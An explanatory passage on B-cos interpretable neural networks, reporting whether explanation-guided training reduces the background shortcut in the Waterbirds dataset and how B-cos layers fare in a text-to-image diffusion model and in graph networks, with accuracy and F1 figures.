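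A better-looking map doesn't prove that the network has stopped using the background. A B-cos explanation holds W(x) fixed, so the background could still influence the decision by changing the weights on the bird. Only a test on images where the shortcut fails can show whether the network still relies on it. Rao and colleagues ran this test with Waterbirds-100, an artificial data set in which every training image of a waterbird has water behind it and every landbird has land. In the test images, both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds.

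An unguided B-cos network recognised 43.4% of the waterbirds shown on land. When guided by boxes on 1% of the training images, it recognised 56.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2%. The improvement held on average over four runs. But with only two classes, 56.1% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the network evidently still relied heavily on the background.

The shortcut in Waterbirds was also planted, so the researchers knew about it before they looked at any heatmaps. Waterbirds therefore tests whether explanations can help correct a known fault. The tench and trash can examples show that explanations can also reveal faults that were unknown. None of these studies both finds an unsuspected cue and produces a corrected model that passes a new test.

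### Outside image classification

B-cos layers also work in networks that generate images or classify graphs, but these networks may lose accuracy or completeness. In the text-to-image generator of *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, each word of the prompt gets a share of the credit for the picture. When the generator left out a shark mentioned in the prompt, the word "shark" received 0.18%, so a low share can warn that something is missing. But the words' contributions don't add up to the image, because the generator also starts from random noise, which acts like a bias. Image quality was also lower than with ordinary layers. The graph networks of Groß and colleagues keep the exact sum, provided each node adds up its neighbours' messages rather than, for instance, taking their maximum. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on one set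 of real molecules and from 0.79 to 0.73 on another, but rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits turned into graphs.
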